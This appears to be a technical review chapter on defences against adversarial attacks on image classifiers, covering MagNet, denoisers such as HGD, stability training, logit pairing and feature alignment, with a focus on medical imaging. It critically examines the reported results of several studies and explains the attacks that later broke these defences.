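*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) is the best-known defence built on the surface argument. It has two components, neither of which needs adversarial images for training. A detector rejects images that seem far from the surface, and a "reformer" sends the remaining images through an auto-encoder before they reach the classifier.

One type of detector measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between an image and the auto-encoder's copy of it, on the assumption that the auto-encoder poorly reproduces images unlike its training data. Another type compares the classifier's probabilities for the image with those for the copy, which should be nearly the same if the image is ordinary.

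Meng and Chen tested MagNet on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, and MagNet raised it to between 77.5% and 93.7%, depending on how the attack measured distance. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%. Against FGSM at a budget of about 13 levels, it scored 100%, higher than on clean images, which is possible because Meng and Chen count a rejected image as a correct decision. That is reasonable if a person then looks at the image, but the figures do not show how often the reformer recovered the right answer.

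These attacks did not take the defence into account. Meng and Chen call them "blackbox" because the attacker lacked MagNet's parameters, although it had all of the classifier's. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the reformer and classifier together, accuracy fell to zero. They regard this as more or less unavoidable, since a defended classifier is itself an imperfect classifier.

To make the defence harder to predict, MagNet's designers trained eight auto-encoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and used one chosen at random for each image. Noise computed against one auto-encoder nearly always succeeded if the same one was chosen and failed more than 90% of the time if it was not. Average accuracy was therefore about 81%, which is roughly 93% multiplied by the seven-in-eight chance of a different choice. This figure mostly measures how often the attacker guesses wrong,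 and it assumes the attacker prepares for one auto-encoder at a time.

Carlini and Wagner dropped that assumption. They trained 32 auto-encoders of their own, without access to the defender's, and searched for a single image x′ that would fool all of them:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|^2 + c \sum_j \ell\left(f(R_j(x'))\right) + k \sum_j \max\left(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\right)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the classifier f gets closer to assigning the attacker's chosen class to the output of each reformer R_j. The third is zero only when every detector score D_j is below its threshold τ_j, so that no detector rejects the image. The constants c and k balance the terms.

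The resulting images fooled the defender's own copy of MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The attacker had to make changes about 37% and 50% larger, respectively, than against an undefended classifier. In the same experiments, a defence based mainly on training with Gaussian noise raised the required change by about 30% and 20%, so MagNet's gain was also modest.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a further weakness against attacks that keep the sum of the pixel changes small rather than the largest change. Meng and Chen had written that they could not rule out that MagNet did well only because the attacks of the time were too weak.

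### Error amplification

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are at most 32 pixels wide. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, tried denoising full-size ImageNet photographs. The bottleneck in their convolutional auto-encoder lost so much detail that accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

They replaced it with a U-Net, a design from biomedical image segmentation. A U-Net has extra connections from each encoder layer to the decoder layer of the same resolution, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. Their U-Net also had an easier task, because it estimated the noise and subtracted it from the input instead of rebuilding the photograph. Clean accuracy recovered to 75.3%.

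At a budget of 16 levels, the U-Net reduced the average pixel difference between the attacked photograph and the original by about 62%, while the auto-encoder reduced it by only 18%. But under the defence-unaware attack, the classifier was right 36.7% of the time behind the auto-encoder and only 13.8% of the time behind the U-Net, which was slightly worse than with no denoiser.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the leftover noise through the classifier. For each layer l they computed

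$$E_l = \frac{\left\| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \right\|}{\left\| f_l(x) \right\|}$$

where f_l(x) stands for the features of the clean image at that layer and f_l(x̂) for those of the denoised one. At the pixels, E was small. It grew from layer to layer, and at the top it was almost as large as for the attacked image with no denoising, and much larger than for an image with random noise. They call this error amplification.

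The arithmetic of the linear classifier shows why partial denoising achieves so little. A denoiser that shrinks every pixel change by 62% reduces an attack with a budget of 16 levels to the equivalent of one with 6, but undefended medical classifiers fail at about one level. Given the factor of 672 for the mole photograph, the denoiser would have to remove about 99.85% of the attacker's noise to make the remainder no more harmful than random noise of the original strength.

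### Comparing outputs instead of pixels

Since pixel differences were a poor guide to the diagnosis, Liao and colleagues stopped training on them. Their high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD, is the same U-Net with a different loss:

$$L = \left\| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \right\|_1$$

The training program sends the denoised image and the clean original through the classifier, whose parameters stay fixed, and adjusts the denoiser to bring its outputs for the two images at a chosen layer closer together. One version compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer. The version Liao and colleagues preferred compares the logits, the scores just before softmax. Neither version needs labels, because the classifier's response to the clean image is the target. A third version uses labels and the ordinary classification loss.

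HGD does need adversarial images. Liao and colleagues made 210,000 of them from 30,000 photographs, using FGSM and iterated FGSM on three networks, with budgets from 1 to 16. The results at the largest budget were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Defence-unaware attack, ε = 16 | Transfer attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Auto-encoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
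| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, logit loss (HGD) | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

Ensemble adversarial training, the strongest known defence for large images at the time, trains the classifier on adversarial images from several other networks. HGD beat it on both attacks with a fraction of the training data. But the test attacks were of the same kinds as those in HGD's training set, which favours HGD.

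HGD's output images contain more pixel noise than the attacked images it receives. Liao and colleagues found that HGD removes some of the adversarial noise but also adds a pattern that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer. They call it an "anti-adversarial transformer". The surface argument therefore does not explain HGD's success, because HGD does not restore the original image. Its output is also tuned to a classifier and may be no use to a radiologist who wants to inspect the classifier's input.

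### HGD against an attacker who knows about it

Liao and colleagues label the defence-unaware test "white-box". In a footnote, they concede that Carlini and Wagner would call these attacks "oblivious", meaning that the attacker does not know about the defence. They argue that attackers seldom have the parameters of a working system, so resistance to black-box attacks is the more desirable goal.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network. HGD has no random or non-differentiable step, so standard PGD could follow the gradient of L(f(g(x)), y) back to the pixels. With a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0%, whereas Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2% at that budget with the defence-unaware attack. Athalye and Carlini could also make the system return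 any class they chose, with 100% success.

They argue that security against an oblivious attacker has no practical use. Carlini and Wagner had introduced that attacker only as an extremely weak test, to show that some defences fail even against it. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and even a black-box attacker may know the type of defence and lack only its parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

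HGD had some evidence in its favour on that last point. In 2017 Google Brain ran a contest at the machine learning conference NIPS in which teams submitted attacks and defences without seeing one another's entries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images, with budgets from 4 to 16 levels, and tested all 107 defences on the resulting images. HGD came first, with an average of 95.3% correct. The runner-up scored 92.4%, and the best of the organisers' baselines scored 77.3%.

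The average makes HGD look safer than it was. Of the 156 attacks submitted, 65 were targeted, and these hardly ever transferred to unknown models. Against the most damaging attack, HGD was right only 11.8% of the time. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy scored 53.6%, although it finished 24th overall. The worst case is more relevant to security because an attacker who can try several methods needs only one that works. HGD's entry also averaged four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and two of the four had been adversarially trained, so its results cannot be attributed to the denoisers alone.

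A follow-up contest in 2018 allowed a budget of 32 levels. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) tested attacks on the HGD entry, which was public by then. The attack that had won in 2017, computed on eight classifiers, fooled it on 69.9% of images, and a network trained in advance to generate adversarial noise fooled it on 100%. Neither attack used HGD's denoisers, but two of HGD's four classifiers were among the models used to compute the noise. The larger budget also makes the two contests hard to compare. The second contest does show that resistance to one year's transfer attacks did not guarantee resistance to the next year's.

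Researchers still propose front-end denoisers. In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) use a transformer that processes the image together with its fine-detail components, because they found that attacks corrupt fine detail most. Deleting this detail would reduce accuracy on clean images, since the classifier relies on it. Kurakin and colleagues note that adversarial noise often also has a substantial coarse component, which a filter for fine detail would miss. *Trans-defense* trains the denoiser on pixel differences and then retrains the classifier on denoised images, so it loses the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged. Pramanick and colleagues tested it only on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

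### COVID-19 X-rays

Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, tested HGD on chest X-rays of healthy people, patients with COVID-19 and patients with other pneumonia. They trained a VGG-19 network as the classifier, attacked it with FGSM and PGD at random budgets between 0.8 and 8 (apparently in levels), and trained the denoiser with the same network. They then put the denoiser in front of COVID-Net, a separately developed classifier, and tested it on the adversarial images computed against VGG-19.

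| | VGG-19 | COVID-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no denoiser | 91% | 87% |
| Attacked images (FGSM), no denoiser | 8% | 64% |
| Attacked, denoiser with pixel loss | 8% | 64% |
| Attacked, denoiser with logit loss | 82% | 33% |
| Attacked, denoiser with both losses | 76% | 38% |

On VGG-19, the results match those of Liao and colleagues. The denoiser trained with the pixel loss recovered none of the accuracy lost to the attack, while the one trained with the logit loss recovered most of it. On COVID-Net, the logit-trained denoiser reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

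Kansal and colleagues also give F1 scores, which combine how many cases of a disease a classifier finds with how many of its diagnoses of that disease are correct. With the logit-trained denoiser, COVID-Net's F1 score was 0.00 for COVID-19, 0.00 for pneumonia and 0.50 for healthy lungs. These scores and the 33% accuracy match what a classifier would get by calling every X-ray healthy when a third of them are healthy. Under the attack without the denoiser, the F1 score for COVID-19 was at least 0.63.

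Kansal and colleagues attribute the failure to the denoiser's dependence on VGG-19, which fits with HGD's tendency to add a pattern that suits its own classifier. But Liao and colleagues had moved a denoiser from one ImageNet classifier to another with almost no loss of accuracy (71.7%, against 72.9% for a denoiser trained with the second classifier, at ε = 16). This may be because their training set included attacks on several networks, while Kansal and colleagues' included attacks on only one. Kansal and colleagues don't report COVID-Net's accuracy on clean X-rays passed through the denoiser, so it is unclear whether the attack contributed to the failure.

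They call the first test "white box" and the second "black box", but they define the terms by whether the denoiser was trained with the classifier it protects. The attacker did not take the denoiser into account in either test. The 82% is therefore comparable with the 75.2% that Liao and colleagues reported on ImageNet before Athalye and Carlini reduced it to zero. The COVID-Net result suggests that a ready-made denoiser may not protect a different classifier well, but it doesn't show how a denoiser trained for COVID-Net would do against transfer attacks.

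### Pneumonia X-rays

*Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) tested an auto-encoder in front of VGG-16, VGG-19 and a combination of two smaller networks. The data were about 5,800 chest X-rays of children aged one to five, labelled normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. The classifiers' accuracy was between 82.6% and 86% on clean images and fell to between 28% and 38% under FGSM and PGD. With the auto-encoder, accuracy under attack was between 31% and 49%, and the largest gain was 16 percentage points. The attacks were not adapted to the auto-encoder.

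Their auto-encoder departs from the textbook design in two ways. It was trained with clean X-rays as both input and target, so its training never involved removing noise. It also hardly has a bottleneck. The input is a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 numbers, while the code is a stack of 32 grids of 56 by 56, or 100,352 numbers. Because the code is twice the size of the image, the network is not forced to discard anything.

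The attack results are hard to believe as they stand. With three equally common classes, guessing gives 33% accuracy, so every classifier was already near chance at the smallest attack budget, 0.001. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that budget is about a quarter of one 8-bit intensity level, too small a change to store in an 8-bit file. Raising the budget 400-fold, to about 102 levels, had almost no further effect on accuracy.

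The recall figures in a second table raise further doubt. They are averaged over the classes in proportion to class size, which makes them mathematically the same as accuracy, and they do match the accuracies for attacked images. For clean images, however, they are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.35, while the reported accuracies are all above 82%. If those recall figures are right, the classifiers were guessing even on clean images, perhaps because of a fault in preparing the test images or labels. The abstract's "67%" drop in accuracy is also inconsistent with the underlying figures of 86% and 33%, a drop of 53 points. The study isn't good evidence that auto-encoders protect pneumonia classifiers or that they fail to.

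### One-pixel attacks on four kinds of image

A one-pixel attack changes very few pixels, sometimes just one, but may change them by any amount. Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images*, used this attack on skin photographs, pathology slides, chest X-rays and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina made with light). They trained several denoisers, including a new auto-encoder, on impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. They then applied the denoisers to the attacked images.

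Random noise is a sensible substitute for a one-pixel attack because both leave isolated pixels that clash with their neighbours, and a denoiser can fix such a pixel from its surroundings. Random noise prepares a network poorly for FGSM or PGD because those attacks rely on many tiny changes adding up, which a one-pixel attack does not. Tsai and a co-author had earlier studied the one-pixel attack in *Medical images under tampering*, where they say that it may not be the strongest attack but could also happen by accident.

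Tsai and colleagues report that their auto-encoder did consistently well on all four kinds of image, but they judged it by standard image-quality measures, which score how closely the restored image matches the original. These scores are a risky substitute for diagnostic accuracy because the classifier can amplify whatever noise the denoiser leaves behind. On ImageNet, the U-Net removed the most pixel noise but protected the classifier least. Amplification may be less of a problem with one-pixel attacks, because repairing the altered pixel leaves little noise. Tsai and colleagues state that robustness to attacks that change many pixels, such as PGD or AutoAttack, is not guaranteed.

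*Siamese Denoising Autoencoders for Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) does include those attacks, along with FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two others, in tests on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans, retinal photographs and skin images. It reports that its defence gives higher classification accuracy than either no defence or earlier denoising defences. AutoAttack is a demanding test of this defence if it targets the denoiser and classifier together, but if it targets the classifier alone, it ignores the defence, as did the attacks that HGD withstood.

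## Training the classifier to give noisy and clean images the same features

To train HGD, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's outputs for denoised and clean images, but they left the classifier itself unchanged. Feature alignment uses the same kind of comparison to train the classifier. The training program sends an image x and a noisy copy x′ through the network and adds a penalty for the distance between their features:

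$$L_{total} = L(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D\left(f_l(x),\, f_l(x')\right)$$

Here L is the ordinary classification loss, f_l(x) stands for the features at a chosen layer l, D measures distance, and λ is the penalty weight.

The penalty applies only during training. Afterwards, the classifier diagnoses the mole photograph in one pass, as an undefended classifier would. There is no separate component for an attacker to overlook, so an ordinary white-box attack on the classifier is already defence-aware, although gradient masking can still make the attack fail. As with adversarial training, a hospital has to replace its existing classifier.

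Some defences that compare features are still denoisers. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, trained an auto-encoder by comparing features at three layers of a separate VGG-16 network, and tested it against attackers who did not know about the defence. Sivamani argues that the extra network makes an end-to-end attack very difficult. But VGG-16 is used only during training, so a defence-aware attacker could ignore it and follow the gradient through the auto-encoder and the classifier, as Athalye and Carlini did with HGD.

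### How feature alignment differs from similar methods

The simplest way to use noisy copies is to add them to the training set with the same labels as the originals, a form of data augmentation. The network then has to classify both versions correctly, but it may use quite different features for each. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) describes the same limitation in adversarial training, which gives the network no information that an adversarial image is more similar to its original than to any other image of the same class.

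Suppose a network has only two features, one for even colouring and one for a ragged border. Its melanoma score is the border feature minus the colour feature, and a score above zero means melanoma. The table compares the photograph of the harmless mole with two noisy copies, using squared differences for both penalties:

| | Colour | Border | Score | Classification loss | Penalty on scores | Penalty on features |
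|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.20 | | |
| Noisy copy A | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Noisy copy B | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

The network classifies the clean photograph and both copies correctly. Copy B gets the same score as the clean photograph, so neither data augmentation nor a penalty on scores distinguishes them. The penalty on features does, because both of copy B's features differ from the clean photograph's, even though the differences cancel in the score.

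Logit pairing penalises differences between two images' scores. Images with identical features at the last layer before the scores also have identical scores, but images with identical scores can have different features. A ResNet-18 computes its scores from 512 features. With two diagnoses, only one direction among those 512 affects the probabilities, so the features can differ in the other 511 directions without changing the answer. Feature alignment penalises differences in all 512 directions, which is more than the diagnosis needs and may restrict the network for no benefit.

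"Aligning features" can also refer to adapting a classifier to a new hospital. *RoMIA*, a framework for making chest X-ray models more robust, cites a study in which models trained at one hospital did considerably worse on images from another. The usual remedy is to make the overall distribution of features similar at both hospitals. This method can't compare two versions of the same image, because the hospitals have different patients. Matching distributions is also a weaker requirement than matching each image to its noisy copy. If noise gave a harmless mole the features of a melanoma, and the melanoma those of the mole, the overall distribution would stay the same but both diagnoses would be wrong. The two ideas overlap in the literature. *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Hao, Arefan and colleagues, 2024) cites work that treats clean and adversarial images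 as two domains, like images from two hospitals.

### The neighbour loss

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Medical Image Diagnosis with Denoising Convolutional Neural Networks*, brought feature alignment to skin photographs and chest X-rays. They make a noisy copy x′ᵢ of each training image xᵢ by adding to every pixel a random number drawn uniformly from −σ to σ. The neighbour loss is the distance between the two sets of features, here averaged over N images:

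$$L_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\left(f_l(x_i),\, f_l(x'_i)\right)$$

The layer l is the final convolutional layer. In a ResNet-18 that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, this layer outputs 512 grids of 7 by 7, or 25,088 numbers. The program can draw new noise throughout training, so the network sees many noisy copies of each image. The complete loss is

$$L = L_c + \lambda_n L_n + \lambda_a L_a$$

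where L_a belongs to an auto-encoder built into the classifier. The classification loss L_c covers both the clean images and the noisy ones, so the method includes data augmentation. To find out what the neighbour loss itself contributes, one would have to compare it with a classifier trained on the same noisy images without the penalty.

Minimising the neighbour loss alone could make the classifier useless. The two-feature network could output (1, 1) for every image. Every distance would then be zero, but so would every score, and the network would give melanoma a probability of 50% for every photograph. The classification loss counters this because it would be 0.69 for every image, compared with 0.20 for the clean mole in the table. Training can reduce the total loss by moving the features of moles and melanomas apart again, provided the neighbour penalty doesn't outweigh the gain. Xue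 and colleagues set λₙ to 1 for skin photographs because a weight of 10 could reduce clean accuracy. HGD doesn't have this problem because its classifier is fixed, so the clean image's features cannot move.

The classification loss also doesn't stop the network from lowering the neighbour loss without becoming more robust. If the network divides all its features by 10 and multiplies the weights of its last layer by 10, the scores stay the same and the classifier is exactly as easy to attack, but every squared distance between features is 100 times smaller. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that Xue and colleagues also used, limits this rescaling. Even so, a small neighbour loss means little unless the feature distances between images with different diagnoses remain large by comparison.

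### From random neighbours to adversarial ones

An adversarial image is, by definition, close to the clean image in its pixels. To justify the neighbour loss, Xue and colleagues reason that the adversarial image's features must be relatively far from the clean ones, since the network gives it a different diagnosis. This fits the error amplification that Liao and colleagues measured and Ma's finding that adversarial noise moved features far from their normal values. However, the features only have to cross the decision boundary, which may be a short distance away.

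The next step is sound because the last stage of the network receives only the features. If the convolutional layers gave every image in the neighbourhood of the mole photograph the same features, no change within that neighbourhood could alter the diagnosis.

Training on every image in the neighbourhood is impossible, so Xue and colleagues train on a random sample. They "expect" this to make adversarial neighbours more likely to map to the same point too. The case for using random noise depends on this expectation, but they do not derive it.

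There is some truth in the expectation. For faint noise, a feature behaves roughly like the score of the linear classifier, with each pixel's gradient gᵢ in place of its weight. With squared distance, the average penalty on one feature over many random copies is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i^2$$

while the most that an attacker with budget ε can change the feature is

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i| \;\le\; \epsilon\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i^2}$$

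Reducing the penalty therefore lowers an upper limit on what the attacker can achieve, but that limit starts very high. If all the gradients have the same size and ε equals σ, the attacker can again move the feature 672 times as far as random noise does. The penalty would then have to fall by a factor of 672², or about 450,000, before the attack moved the feature no farther than random noise did at the start.

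This approximation holds only for faint noise, and the features may respond to stronger noise in more complicated ways. Xue and colleagues trained for 80 epochs, or passes through the training set. With one new noisy copy per pass, the network would be trained on 80 random noise directions around each photograph, where there are 150,528 independent directions. Learning from one photograph partly carries over to others, but none of the photographs has noise chosen by an attacker.

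### Stability training

The neighbour loss closely resembles stability training, which Zheng, Song and colleagues developed for natural noise in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016). They wanted networks to respond consistently to nearly identical images. In one of their examples, a classifier gave "fox" a probability of 27% in one video frame and 63% in the next, although the frames looked the same.

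Their loss has the same form as the general formula above, with Gaussian noise added to each pixel. For finding similar images, D is the Euclidean distance between features. For classification, it compares the output probabilities:

$$D = -\sum_j P(y_j|x)\,\log P(y_j|x')$$

Zheng and colleagues call this the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, but their formula is the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also falls when the network becomes more confident about the clean image, so minimising it encourages confidence as well as consistency.

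Unlike Xue's method, stability training applies the classification loss to clean images only. Zheng and colleagues chose this because adding Gaussian noise to the training images hurt their image-ranking network. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2. Stability training made the network's features more useful for recognising copies of a picture that had been JPEG-compressed, shrunk or cropped. Zheng and colleagues retrained only the final layers to save computation, and they report that retraining the whole network worked equally well.

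*Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared stability training with data augmentation on ImageNet. Stability training did as well or better for specific distortions, and it consistently improved robustness to a wider range of distortions not seen in training. It was also less sensitive to the choice of settings. The tests included adversarial examples, but doing better than data augmentation with random noise is a low standard for a defence against attackers.

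Zheng and colleagues write that making a network robust to one class of perturbations does not make it robust to others. They use this to argue for training on general-purpose Gaussian noise instead of particular distortions. The same point is also a reason to doubt that training on random noise prepares a network for an attack.

### Logit pairing and its failure

Goodfellow, who had worked on stability training, later helped develop a version that uses adversarial images. In adversarial logit pairing, the training program attacks the network as it learns, and then penalises the difference between the scores z for each clean image and its adversarial copy x̃:

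$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i) \right\|^2$$

J is the loss for ordinary adversarial training, here on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and m is the number of pairs in a batch. This avoids the doubtful step in the argument for the neighbour loss, because an attack now finds the noisy copies. It also takes a lot of computation. Kannan and colleagues needed about six days on more than 50 GPUs to train on ImageNet.

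"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reports that logit pairing raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9%. The attacks were white-box and targeted, used at most ten steps, and could change each pixel by up to 16 levels.

Kannan and colleagues also tried two methods that need less computation and no adversarial images. Clean logit pairing penalises score differences between randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large scores. They had included clean logit pairing as a control and were surprised when it gave high robustness on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. In hindsight, this result was a warning sign, because there is no obvious reason why making the scores of a mole and a melanoma more alike would make either image harder to attack.

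Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan's team had released. At the same budget, a targeted attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6% and made it predict the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The attack was ordinary PGD with more steps. Increasing the steps from 20 to 100 already reduced accuracy significantly, and Engstrom and colleagues used up to 1,000.

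Their plots help explain why short attacks had failed. Around some images, logit pairing had made the loss surface lower and bumpier, a form of gradient masking, so PGD needed more steps to find an existing harmful change. Kannan's team acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released, so outsiders could not check the 27.9% directly.

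Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, then tested the whole family. They trained the two cheaper methods with added Gaussian noise, as Kannan's team had done for its best clean-pairing results. Their strongest attack used larger steps, more of them, and many random starting points (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10). The budgets were 76.5 levels on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with standard settings and under this strongest attack:

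| Training method | MNIST, standard | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images clean | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |

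The two methods that need little computation are the closest of these to the neighbour loss, since they combine random noise with a penalty on what the network computes and use no adversarial images. The neighbour loss differs in comparing each image with its own noisy copy, so the failure of these two methods doesn't prove that the neighbour loss fails. It does show that a penalty of this general kind can raise accuracy under a standard PGD test on MNIST by 60 or 70 points while providing almost no real robustness.

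Pairing with adversarial images worked better, but it added little to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. When all the training images were adversarial, adding logit pairing reduced robust accuracy from 6.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.0% to 85.7% on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains they found came from real robustness or from a distorted loss surface that still hindered the attack.

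### Aligning medical images with their adversarial copies

More recent medical work also uses adversarial copies. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DGHFA*, start from large medical vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. These models are too slow for many clinics, so they train a small ResNet-18 to imitate one, a process called distillation. Part of the training loss aligns the small network's features E(x) for a clean image with those of several adversarial copies x̃ₛ of increasing strength s:

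$$L = \sum_{s=1}^{S} w_{s,t}\left\| E(x) - E(\tilde{x}_s) \right\|_2^2, \qquad w_{s,t} = \frac{e^{\beta s t/T}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta s' t/T}}$$

The weights w are equal at epoch t = 0 and shift towards the stronger attacks over the T epochs of training. This schedule is meant to stop the network from fitting only the strongest attacks. With β = 2, the value used in the experiments, and strengths numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the strongest copy ends up with about 86% of the weight. The formula never gives a mild copy more weight than a strong one, although Xiao and colleagues describe the schedule as favouring mild copies at first.

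They tested the method on pathology images with nine classes and on chest X-rays with two, at a budget of 8 levels. AdaAD in the table is the best earlier distillation method they tested:

| Training method | Pathology, clean | Pathology, AutoAttack | X-ray, clean | X-ray, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 44.5% | 78.2% | 29.5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 75.8% | 62.7% | 70.2% | 46.7% |
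| AdaAD | 93.2% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 66.9% |
| DGHFA | 95.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 68.4% |

DGHFA did best on every measure, and clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy. The method also transfers information about the large model's gradients, so feature alignment accounts for only part of the improvement. In a test on the pathology images, Xiao and colleagues found that adding alignment to the other components improved robustness further, but that using more than about six adversarial copies brought no extra benefit.

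But the robust accuracies look too high. The ordinary, undefended classifier still got 44.5% of the pathology images and 29.5% of the X-rays right under AutoAttack, and the large pathology model, fine-tuned without any defence, kept an accuracy of 63.6%. By comparison, the undefended X-ray classifier that Ma and colleagues attacked got almost every image wrong at less than a twentieth of the attack budget used here. The attacks were probably weaker than the stated budget suggests. If so, the ranking of the methods may be right, but the percentages are a poor guide to how the classifiers would do under a full-strength attack.

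The breast cancer study by Hao and colleagues is about robust features too, but it does not measure the distance between clean and adversarial ones. It used 9,548 mammogram images from two collections, one from an unnamed institution and one from a public Chinese database. The extra loss is meant to reward features that correlate with the diagnosis, on clean and adversarial images alike:

$$L_{robust} = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\left|f_{ij}(x)\cdot y\right|\right)$$

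H and W are the height and width of the last convolutional layer's feature grid, and the label y is +1 for cancer and −1 otherwise. Multiplying a number by +1 or −1 does not change its absolute value, so the label has no effect on this formula. As written, the loss rewards large features whether or not they relate to cancer. The printed training objective also gives the term opposite signs for clean and adversarial images, which may be a misprint.

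On the first collection, training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images gave an AUC of 0.66 on clean mammograms and 0.60 under attack. The extra loss raised these to 0.69 and 0.68. On the Chinese collection, it raised them by 0.01, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.66 to 0.67. The larger gain under attack, 0.08, is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.09 in the results without the extra loss. Hao and colleagues report statistically significant differences, but the comparison was with purely adversarial training that also used the extra loss, so the test doesn't isolate the loss's effect.

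The test attack was also very weak, with a budget of 0.0001, a hundredth of the budget used in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 0.03 of an 8-bit level, and rounding would erase it even in a 12-bit file. Hao and colleagues chose this budget to keep the changes invisible, but specialists miss most changes on chest X-rays even when they are a full 8-bit level.

### Which layer to align

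A penalty can compare features at any layer. The best direct comparison comes from outside medicine, in Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025), *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*. Forgery detectors mark the parts of a photograph that someone has edited, and adversarial noise can make them miss the edits. Peng and colleagues trained a pre-processor that adds a correcting pattern to the image, and they kept the detector fixed. They compared training the pre-processor to match pixels with training it to match the detector's features in the first, middle or last third of its layers. The table shows how much of their original performance two detectors, IF-OSN and CoDE, kept with each version:

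| What the training matched | IF-OSN, no attack | IF-OSN, FGSM | CoDE, no attack | CoDE, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 87.0% | 49.3% | 95.1% | 50.6% |
| Early layers | 90.9% | 49.4% | 97.5% | 41.7% |
| Middle layers | 87.5% | 89.4% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| Last layers | 85.4% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 93.0% |

Matching early layers was little or no better than matching pixels. Early features mostly describe edges and textures, which faint noise hardly alters, and the later layers of a fixed detector can amplify whatever difference remains. Matching the last layers protected both detectors well but reduced CoDE's performance on images without adversarial noise. Peng and colleagues considered the middle layers the best compromise, and suggest that the last layers retain too little spatial detail to guide a precise correction.

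This evidence applies only partly to medical classifiers. Marking edited pixels requires more spatial detail than choosing a diagnosis, and the attacks appear to have targeted the detector without the pre-processor. The detector's layers were also fixed, whereas feature alignment trains the later layers too, and they may learn to suppress the remaining noise.

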